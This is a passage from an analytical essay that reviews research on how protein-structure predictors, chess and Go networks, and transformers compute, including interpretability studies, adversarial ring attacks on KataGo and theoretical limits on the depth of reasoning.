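In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied OpenFold and two related programs, ESMFold and Boltz-1. ESMFold replaces the alignment with the output of a protein language model, and Boltz-1 is an open program modeled on AlphaFold 3. Lu and colleagues focused on whether a stretch of chain coils into a helix or forms a hairpin by running straight, turning and coming back alongside itself.

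Researchers ran a network on a protein with a hairpin, copied its internal numbers for that region, and pasted them into the same network while it was processing a protein with a helix there. They also did the reverse. The network keeps one table of numbers for individual residues and another for pairs of residues. In about 10,000 experiments, pasting into both tables in every block gave the region the shape it had in the protein the numbers came from about 40% of the time. The researchers then repeated the successful cases, pasting into only one table in a single block. In ESMFold and OpenFold, changing the residue table worked only in early blocks, and changing the pair table worked in later ones. In Boltz-1, the early stage took place almost entirely in the blocks that process the alignment, and changing the pair table then worked in nearly all the rest of the network.

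The early stage carries chemical information. Lu and colleagues identified a direction in the network's numbers that separates positively from negatively charged residues. They shifted the numbers for two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges, without changing the sequence, and the network often predicted a hairpin instead, as if the two stretches had attracted each other. When they shifted both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge, the network placed the strands about 10 ångströms further apart on average. These changes had the most effect in early blocks, and they had more effect than random changes of the same size.

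In the later stage, the pair table represents the protein's geometry. A simple weighted sum of the numbers in a pair's entry accounted for about 90% of the variation in the distance between the two residues in late blocks, but predicted it poorly in the first block. Shifting the entries towards shorter distances brought strands together and created hairpins. Pasting in entries from a donor's pair table created the intended contacts between residues far apart in the chain, with a median separation of 132 places, in 46 to 73% of cases, compared with 6 to 9% for random changes of equal size.

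Lu and colleagues tested directly whether the later steps in ESMFold depend on the earlier ones. They inserted hairpin information into the first block, then cut the route from the residue table to the pair table. Hardly any hairpins formed when they cut it in the early blocks, but cutting it after block 12 made no difference because the information had already crossed. The later steps in ESMFold therefore do depend on the earlier ones.

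The three networks also represent pairs in similar ways. After a simple mathematical conversion, Lu and colleagues could paste pair entries from one network into another. At best, ESMFold formed hairpins in about 15% of cases with entries from OpenFold and 10% with entries from Boltz-1, compared with 22% with its own. The networks seem to have converged to some extent on similar decompositions, although they have similar designs and learned from many of the same structures.

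Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, tried to list the contents of ESMFold's tables more completely. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each entry as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then had a language model name the features from examples. Of the 2,972 features the language model named in the pair table, 91% were geometric, such as contact between distant residues or the pairing of two strands.

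They then measured what the folding blocks add to the protein language model that feeds them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection of residue contacts rose from 0.636 to 0.954, while detection of whether a residue is buried inside the protein stayed at 0.827. The folding blocks therefore mainly add information about relations between residues. Many of the features in the pair table correspond to relations biologists already have names for. This is more informative than the fact that the features describe pairs, which is expected because each entry in the table belongs to one pair by design.

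This counts against the strongest reading of premise 7, that nobody can follow any of AlphaFold's reasoning. But much remains unexplained, and having names for thousands of features is still far from having a procedure that a biologist could carry out. Even pasting into every block failed in about 60% of Lu and colleagues' experiments, and they mostly studied simple shapes. Liu and colleagues traced which features influence which others, and known biochemistry supported about 73% of the links. One unsupported link ran from a feature for glycine and histidine to a feature for bonds between pairs of cysteines, which involve neither glycine nor histidine. Some of the supported links also rest on loose explanations, such as that leucine tends to be buried and buried residues tend to be near each other. When Liu and colleagues removed a feature, the linked feature changed only 1.42 times as much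 as it did after a comparable control change.

### How much comes from the alignment

A good deal of AlphaFold's success comes from the alignment it receives, though Premise 5 credits the way it processes the protein. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond about 100 brings only small gains. When they left out two large collections of sequences, mostly from microbes in soil, seawater and similar samples, the mean score on the CASP proteins fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Most proteins hardly changed, but a few lost more than 20 points. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape in the early blocks, but needs it much less to refine that shape afterwards.

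Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, tested a similar idea. Predicting a protein's shape from physics requires an accurate energy function and a way to search the enormous number of possible shapes. They proposed that AlphaFold has learned a good energy function but relies on the alignment for the search.

They gave AlphaFold 2 a sequence without an alignment, together with a candidate structure in place of the related protein's structure it normally receives. They removed the candidate's amino acids and most of its side chains so that the structure wouldn't reveal its own sequence. They tested 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidates ranging from good to poor, and scored each candidate by combining AlphaFold's confidence with how closely its output matched the candidate. The scores had an average rank correlation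 of 0.925 with the candidates' true quality, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. DeepAccNet, a network built for this task, reached 0.831, and the handwritten energy function of the program Rosetta reached 0.760.

Without an alignment or a candidate structure, AlphaFold predicted these proteins poorly, averaging 0.408 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It could rank good structures above bad ones but usually couldn't find a good one from the sequence alone.

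This result is a problem for premise 5, because removing the alignment doesn't make the network any narrower. It still has an entry for every pair of residues and updates all of them in every block, yet most of its predictions fail. Roney and Ovchinnikov recovered some of the lost accuracy by adding more search. They connected two copies of AlphaFold so that one generated structures and the other scored them, then adjusted the first copy's input step by step to raise the score. This substantially improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins.

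An alignment is not always necessary. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* points out that AlphaFold is very useful for checking artificial proteins, which have no evolutionary relatives. The essay attributes this to designers choosing tidy, idealised shapes, which make the search much easier. ESMFold also works without an alignment, but its language model has already learned from a huge number of natural sequences.

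AlphaFold computes its confidence in a structure by summarising many local estimates. One score comes from a separate estimate for each residue, and the other from estimated errors for pairs of residues. Each estimate draws on the whole protein through 48 blocks of narrow steps, but no single step compares the complete shape with the complete sequence. This counts against a reply Towell could make, that recognising a good structure is the wide ability because it means judging whether a complete shape suits a complete sequence.

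### Memory and physics

Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely to mean any score that is best near the true structure. A physical energy function would also predict which of two realistic shapes a protein prefers and how often it changes between them. AlphaFold does badly on this stricter test.

Some proteins switch between two quite different folds. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 of them in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, and counted a success only when a method produced both folds. Both folds of every protein were public before DeepMind trained the version of AlphaFold 2 the researchers used, so the network had probably seen them.

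| Method | Successes out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard versions | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for groups of proteins | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF, which masks parts of the alignment | 7 |
| AF-cluster, which divides the alignment into groups of similar sequences | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

The combined figure of 35% took more than 280,000 predictions. For seven fold-switching proteins outside the training data, roughly the same number of additional predictions found the alternative fold only once. AlphaFold 2's confidence was also misleading. About 30% of all AF-cluster predictions matched neither real fold, compared with nearly 70% of its highest-ranked predictions. Between lower-energy and higher-energy folds, AlphaFold 2 favoured the lower-energy one only half the time.

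Chakravarty and colleagues conclude that some of the successes came from memorised structures. This is hard to settle because a network trained on both folds could have either memorised or inferred them. Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé therefore retrained AlphaFold 2 with alternative shapes left out. According to the review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, the retrained network, CFold, predicted 57% of the missing shapes, mostly where the change was small or moderate. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used CFold to test fold switching directly. The review reports that CFold systematically failed on fold-switching proteins whose alternative fold was absent from its training data.

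These results are consistent with Roney and Ovchinnikov's. Separating a nearly correct structure from a badly wrong one is easier than comparing two structures that the same protein adopts. AlphaFold could have learned enough to do the first but not the second.

The 192 intermediate structures also do not appear to retrace the steps by which a real protein folds. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, collected 170 proteins for which experiments had shown whether the chain folds in one stage or passes through intermediates. DeepMind supplied AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures for all of them. Predictions based on these structures were right about 61% of the time, compared with about 66% for a simple rule that used only the length of the chain.

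Placing small molecules is a harder version of the same problem for AlphaFold 3 and similar programs, because a drug has no evolutionary relatives to compare. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* notes that AlphaFold 3 put 80.5% of molecules within 2 ångströms of the right position on one standard test. But *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the programs do much worse on molecules and binding sites unlike those in their training data, by every measure of success it used.

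Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, used examples designed to expose this. One of them, described in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, involves the protein CDK2, which has a pocket that holds ATP, a small molecule that cells use to carry energy. The researchers replaced every residue in the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side chains that hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and two similar programs all still placed ATP in the same position. When they filled the pocket with bulky phenylalanine instead, the programs still put ATP there, overlapping other atoms. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) summarises the study as evidence that these programs largely interpolate within their training data. It also cites work in which AlphaFold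 and ESMFold kept predicting the same structure for single proteins after disruptive mutations.

The evidence from Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, is more mixed. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) introduced a way to measure how often the program would produce rare shapes without waiting for them to turn up by chance. Experiments find chignolin, an artificial protein of ten residues, unfolded about 45% of the time, but Boltz-2 gives it a 0.0025% chance of leaving the folded state. For the enzyme Src, Boltz-2 produced only the inactive form, even among very rare predictions. However, the parts of Src that varied most in those predictions were the ones that move when the real enzyme becomes active.

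In another of Hasyim's tests, a drug-like molecule could bind to either of two pockets in the protein p38α. With only that molecule present, Boltz-2 put it in the main pocket 99.97% of the time. When Hasyim added a second molecule that occupies the main pocket, Boltz-2 put the first in the other pocket 99.99% of the time. Both arrangements match experiments, and a conventional physics calculation agreed with Boltz-2 about the barrier the molecule must cross to leave that pocket. But both arrangements also match structures in the training data. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has learned some physics and memorised some structures.

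These failures are less strange given what DeepMind trained AlphaFold to do. Jumper and colleagues say that it predicts the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. Most of those structures come from crystals, which hold proteins in one shape. Memorisation can't fully explain AlphaFold's accuracy, though. AlphaFold 2 is accurate on new folds, and Jänes and Beltrao report that OpenFold still made reasonable predictions for protein families that its developers had left out of training.

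IsoDDE, a newer program from DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, is roughly twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the cases least like the training data. The company has published little about how IsoDDE works, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain comes from a better design or from private data. Another newer program, Apple's SimpleFold, predicts structures without an alignment or a pair table, so triangle updates are evidently not the only good way to do it. The detailed findings about AlphaFold's tables may not apply to programs without them.

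### Whether the pairs have to change together

Within a triangle update, the new entry for each pair depends only on the old entries. A computer could therefore update the 250,000 pairs one at a time, in any order, and write the results into a new table. Apart from tiny rounding differences, it would get the same numbers and predict the same structure. The same is true of attention and of the structure module's moves. Updating the pairs in parallel makes AlphaFold much faster, but it doesn't let it find anything that the one-at-a-time version would miss.

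Premise 5 is true only in a weak sense. The position of each residue in the final structure can depend on every other residue, and AlphaFold revises its estimates for all the pairs in each block, which nobody could do in their head. But it does this through hundreds of sequential rounds of steps that each relate two or three residues. AlphaFold can run as a serial decomposition without losing any information, contrary to Towell's claim that serial decomposition loses the information that matters.

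A person mainly lacks the millions of learned numbers that determine how each step combines its inputs, and the time to carry out so many steps. Researchers can so far express only a small part of those numbers as rules. That is a better reason than width to think that people could not have done what AlphaFold does.

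## Chess and Go networks that judge a position without search

Board games, unlike proteins, offer a simple way to separate judging a whole from working through its parts. A strong chess or Go program usually has a network that evaluates the whole position in one forward pass and a search that tries out moves one after another. Researchers can switch off the search and measure how well the program plays. If judging the whole position at once were the main source of superhuman play, the program should play almost as well without search.

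### What AlphaZero gains from search

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the game's result from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).

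The program uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many short simulations. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position, favoring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good values so far and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in its averages for the moves that led there. The search can therefore lead AlphaZero to play a move that its network initially rated as improbable. For example, if the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of only 2%, the search may still try it a few times, and it will return to the sacrifice more and more often if the network rates the resulting positions highly.

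The search also trains the network. AlphaZero plays against itself, and gradient descent shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices and its value estimates towards the games' actual results. The network learns to predict in one pass what took the search many passes to find, and the next search starts from better estimates. Even when the network plays without search, its judgement comes largely from searches run during training.

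In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion conventional chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six in a later 1,000-game match. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, AlphaZero was still clearly ahead when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and fell behind only when given a thirtieth.

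Silver and colleagues call this selective search arguably more "human-like", but at one minute a move, AlphaZero still examines about 4.8 million positions. Hassabis, quoted in VentureBeat, estimates that a grandmaster probably looks at about 100 per decision.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much search contributes. They ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, each with and without search. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 75%.

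| Program | Plays the network's most probable move | Uses only the network's values | Searches with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

A search of 400 simulations makes AlphaZero 478 Elo points stronger than the better of its two versions without search, enough to score about 94% against that version. This is very little search, since AlphaZero ran that many simulations in about five thousandths of a second in its first match against Stockfish.

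The gap was even larger in Go. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. Its rating without search was slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. Networks have become much stronger since then, but the best chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, both with search.

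### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues also tested how well a network can play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and picks the move with the highest prediction, without trying out the opponent's replies.

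The program reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. Memorization can't explain the puzzle score, because fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

Its rating against other programs, however, was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: the two groups of players may not have comparable ratings, people often resign lost games while programs play on, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had trouble finishing games it had already won, because it has no memory of its earlier moves. When several moves all look certain to win, it may start one plan and then switch to another. The researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all had a predicted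 winning chance above 99%. The rating of 2,895 includes this help, although the help mattered only in overwhelmingly good positions.

This result is some of the better evidence for Towell's view. If Hassabis's estimate is right, the program looked at fewer positions per move than a grandmaster does, so it must have got more out of each one. But the network learned its judgement from Stockfish, which does search. At 50 milliseconds per estimate, Stockfish would have needed about 24 years on one processor to label the data. The network compresses the results of that calculation, much as a chess master's stock of familiar patterns comes from years of play and study. Stockfish, rated 2,713 against other programs, also remained stronger than the network.

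In one of their smaller experiments, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The two-layer network solved 54.7% of the puzzles, the eight-layer network 79.5%, and the 16-layer network 81.3%. Every layer in these networks uses attention to compare the whole position, so the deeper ones gained by having more steps in sequence, not by taking in more of the board at once. Four layers did worse than two and 32 did no better than eight, but the difference between shallow and deep networks is large.

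Leela's developers have since further improved its play without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a newer Leela network that chooses a move in one forward pass through 15 layers, and reports that it won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. That opponent was far below grandmaster strength, so the match is weaker evidence of the network's strength than the ratings are.

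### Look-ahead inside one forward pass

A network with 15 layers performs at least 15 steps in sequence. It could use them to combine many rules of thumb about the current position, such as that a knight attacking two pieces is usually good, or to work out future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that an earlier Leela network, run without search, works out future moves.

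Leela keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can investigate where it stores information about a future move. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If each player's turn counts as one move, the right first move depends on the third.

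The researchers then made a small change to each board, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. As Lu and colleagues did with protein networks, they copied internal numbers from one run into another, in this case from the run on the altered board into the run on the original. They did this one square and one layer at a time and measured how much it lowered Leela's probability of choosing the right move.

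In the early layers, the most important square was the one the researchers had altered. In the middle layers it was the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example), and in the late layers it was the square of the first move. Replacing the numbers for the third move's square in layer 10 reduced the chance of the right move from, for example, 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most sensitive of the 61 remaining squares had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

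Leela has about 1.5 million attention weights, and one of them often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting this one weight to zero cut the chance of the right move from 50% to 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095 weights in the same part of the network to zero had much less effect. Other parts have attention patterns that match the way a knight, bishop or rook moves, and Leela seems to use them to compute what a piece could do from its future square. Blocking this information for the piece that makes the third move cut the chance of the right move from 50% to 18% or less in 60% of the puzzles tested.

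The researchers also trained a simple formula to read the third move's landing square from Leela's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

Leela's seemingly instant judgement of the whole board therefore includes a short calculation, in which later layers use what earlier layers computed about a future move. Leela may not always play this way, because Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose positions that are hard to judge without looking ahead. Most of these involved a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in those that didn't. They also followed only one line of play and could not say exactly what procedure the network uses.

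In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, although how it does so varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines whether look-ahead fails on puzzles that the network "forgets", or works normally but is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead.

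Some judgements may involve very little look-ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a fortress, a position where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely because the stronger side has no way in. Fortresses are notoriously difficult for programs that rely on search, since nothing decisive happens however far they look. A Leela network found the only move that kept the fortress and correctly judged the position a draw. Strong human players also recognise fortresses, so the example shows that pattern recognition is valuable, but not that the network has a kind people lack.

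### Rings of stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. A player captures an opponent's group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. Whether a group survives often depends on counting liberties correctly.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

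The attack won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million. Yet the attacking program loses to human amateurs, who can see that the ring is in danger. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the program's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer assistance.

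David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network misjudged ring-shaped chains because it counted their liberties more than once. In KataGo's convolutional network, each point on the board exchanged information only with nearby points in each layer. Such a network could count a chain's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works if the chain has ends, but in a ring the total can keep going round and count the same liberties again, so a ring with three liberties might seem to have six or nine. Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded.

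In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether limited width causes the weakness to ring attacks. They built a Go program on a transformer, because attention connects every part of the board in each layer. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans when it searches 32,768 positions per move, but an adapted ring attack won 78% of games against it even when the program searched twice as many.

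Tseng and colleagues also tested two defences based on training. KataGo's developers had started some of its practice games from ring positions, and Tseng and colleagues trained another version through nine rounds in which the attacker and the defender took turns improving. Both defences worked well against the attacks used in training, but neither withstood newly trained ring attacks. These new attacks took more computation to find, and they usually won less often when KataGo searched more. The second row of the table comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research.

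| Program and defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer in place of KataGo's usual network | 65,536 | 78% |

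The new attacks changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but the networks apparently had to learn many of them separately. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer says this is because rings are rare when the program trains by playing itself, and what it learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough.

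A person can count a ring's liberties by going round it stone by stone and stopping at the starting point. Each step involves very little information, and the rule works for a ring of any size. The networks took in the whole board but got the answer wrong, because they had learned estimates that worked for common shapes and no general rule for following a chain. Following the stones one at a time finds a structure that judging the whole board at once misses, which is nearly the opposite of what Towell's third premise would lead us to expect.

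A ladder in Go is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, often diagonally across the whole board. Beginners learn to read ladders early because nearly every move is forced. AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only late in its training, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that another strong program, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled them. KataGo's developers avoided much of the problem by using a small conventional program to read ladders and give the network an input that marks stones an opponent could capture in one.

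The search relies on the network to choose which sequences of moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions, so searching further is not the same as tracing a ring of stones. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, the search spends little time on the moves that would save it.

The weakness may well come from how these programs learn rather than from a limit on what networks can compute. KataGo learned to handle the original attack. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, so we can't infer from their figures how a current version would do, and KataGo has since added support for transformers. The 2025 study of life-and-death problems still lists such attacks among the known flaws of programs trained this way. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, apparently without using such an attack. KataGo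 is still stronger than any person, but perhaps by less than many had assumed.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero's good moves might come from ideas nobody had thought of, or from ideas people can't grasp. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find out which by extracting concepts from AlphaZero's network and teaching them to four top grandmasters.

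Researchers studying AlphaZero treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, such as one that separates the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves in unseen positions after training on examples of it, and new if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong human players.

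The grandmasters first looked for the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last phase than in the first. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people currently lack, but that people can learn it.

Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The grandmasters may have become used to the type of position or learned that AlphaZero tends to prefer surprising moves. The later positions may also have happened to be easier for them. A comparison with grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions would help separate these explanations. Solving selected positions is also easier than recognising during a game that one of the concepts applies.

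The study shows that some of AlphaZero's superhuman judgement was undiscovered rather than out of human reach, but it can't show how much. Towell could reply that the researchers selected the concepts for being teachable, so it's no surprise that someone could learn them. This is a fair objection to any claim about AlphaZero's knowledge in general, since the concepts that failed the test may include the ones that matter most. But the researchers tested only whether another network could learn a concept, and a network might easily learn something that makes no sense to a grandmaster, so the selection didn't guarantee that a person could learn the concepts.

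The ring attack is less open to this objection, because Wang and colleagues trained the attacking program to win, not to be understood. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as they know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their program found it. Players then learned the method and used it against several other Go programs. But the method is unusually simple, and it exploits a flaw instead of making people better at Go in general. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) makes the broader claim in its title.

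Learning some of a program's ideas is also very different from matching its play. A grandmaster who had learned every concept in the study would still lack AlphaZero's training on 44 million games and its search, which examines millions of positions before a move.

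## How many dependent steps a language model can take

Towell compares people and machines by width, but some problems are hard because they need a long series of steps, each depending on the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blanks don't depend on one another, so several people could fill them in at the same time. In a hard puzzle, most blanks depend on others that the solver has to fill in first, so extra people don't help much.

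Language models are wide in Towell's sense. Almost all of them are transformers, and in each layer every word of the prompt can draw on all the words before it. But developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a prompt of 100,000 words passes through no more layers than a prompt of ten. If a question needs more sequential steps than one pass through the layers allows, the model has to write out intermediate results or guess.

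### What a fixed number of layers can do

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0. They made the realistic assumption that the numbers inside the network have roughly enough digits to record a position in the prompt. A TC0 circuit consists of threshold gates, each of which reads any number of bits and checks whether at least a certain number of them are 1, so one gate can decide a majority vote among 501 people. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, but the number of layers must stay the same. A transformer's forward pass fits within these limits because attention consists mainly of multiplications, additions and divisions, and threshold circuits can do each of these in a fixed number of layers, however many numbers there are to add.

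TC0 is a fair model of the kind of thinking Towell attributes to AI. One gate can take in all 500 variables, and the answer comes after a few steps. But computer scientists consider TC0 weak because they believe it leaves out many problems that ordinary programs solve quickly.

A transformer of fixed depth can do multi-digit addition, though Yuan and colleagues mistakenly list it among the tasks that such a transformer can't do. The school method works from right to left because each column may need a carry from the one before. In 4,996 + 5,004, for example, the carry from the last column travels all the way to the front. But whether a carry arrives in a given column depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add up to 9. If those digits add up to 10 or more, a carry arrives, and otherwise it doesn't. A network can check this for every column in parallel, so the number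 of sequential steps doesn't grow with the length of the numbers.

Tracking the ball in a shell game with five cups is a better candidate for a problem outside TC0. Suppose a text describes thousands of shuffles, each rearranging all five cups, and the reader has to say where the ball ends up. A person can do this by following the ball one shuffle at a time. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that most researchers think TC0 circuits can't do it for an unlimited number of shuffles, although nobody had proved this at the time.

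### Following a pointer through 1,024 tables

The number of steps a problem seems to need can be misleading. Suppose there are 1,024 tables, each with 100 entries, and each entry gives the number of an entry in the next table. Entry 17 of the first table might lead to entry 62 of the second, which might lead to entry 5 of the third. Someone who starts at entry 17 and goes through every table this way has to do 1,024 lookups in order, because each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. A network that did one lookup per layer would need 1,024 layers.

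A faster method joins neighbouring tables. The network looks up each of the first table's 100 entries in the second table, which gives a new table of two-step jumps. It can join the third and fourth tables at the same time, and so on, leaving 512 tables. Joining these in pairs gives four-step jumps, and after ten rounds one table is left. Looking up entry 17 in that table gives the answer, so the serial depth falls from 1,024 to 11. In general, k tables take about log₂ k rounds.

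The faster method requires more computation. It uses 1,023 joins of 100 lookups each, or 102,300 lookups instead of 1,024. At one lookup a second, a person working alone would need 17 minutes for the obvious method and more than 28 hours for the faster one. The faster method is useful only to someone with many helpers or to a machine that works in parallel. So a machine may well follow a procedure that no sensible person working alone would choose, even though no step combines more than two table entries.

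Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, tested whether networks learn this method, using strings of letters in place of tables. The network had to start at the last letter, find the previous occurrence of that letter, move to the letter right after it, and repeat this k times. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a, and the previous a is followed by b, so one hop gives b. The closest b before that one is followed by c, so two hops give c.

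Sanford and colleagues proved that log₂ k + 2 layers, with the logarithm rounded down, are enough for k hops. They then trained small transformers on strings of 100 letters with up to 16 hops. A network with four layers did well on up to four hops, one with five on up to eight, and one with six on up to 16. The networks' attention patterns closely matched the intermediate results of the doubling method, so they had apparently learned it through gradient descent alone.

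Real models could therefore have enough layers for many dependent steps. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated that 32 layers, as in a small language model, are enough to handle problems like the shell game with up to 107 shuffles. With 80 layers, the limit is about 440,000. On these figures, every four extra layers double the limit. Adding neurons to each layer would be much less efficient. If researchers are right about TC0, the number of neurons would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the number of shuffles.

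*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of facts such as "A leads to B". Under its rules for how information spreads through a transformer, L layers can follow a chain of between 2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 and (3ᴸ⁻¹ − 1)/2 steps, depending on the order of the facts in the prompt. For ten layers, that is between 511 and 9,841 steps. The powers of three arise when the order lets a layer join a piece of the chain to both the piece before it and the one after. Tian and colleagues also trained a three-layer network that reached the predicted maximum.

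These results mostly concern what a network could do with the right weights, and training on ordinary text may not find those weights.

### Why one layer can't do two lookups

A single attention layer can process an entire prompt at once and still fail at a question that takes two steps. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and ends with a question about the profession of John's mother.

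Their proof uses a thought experiment in which Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier one message but can't talk to each other. Grace only has to send the name of John's mother. Faye doesn't know who that is, so she has to send the entire list of professions, which takes n log₂ n bits for n people and n possible professions. Similarly, an attention layer has to summarise the professions before it has identified the mother, and the summary can hold only a limited amount of information.

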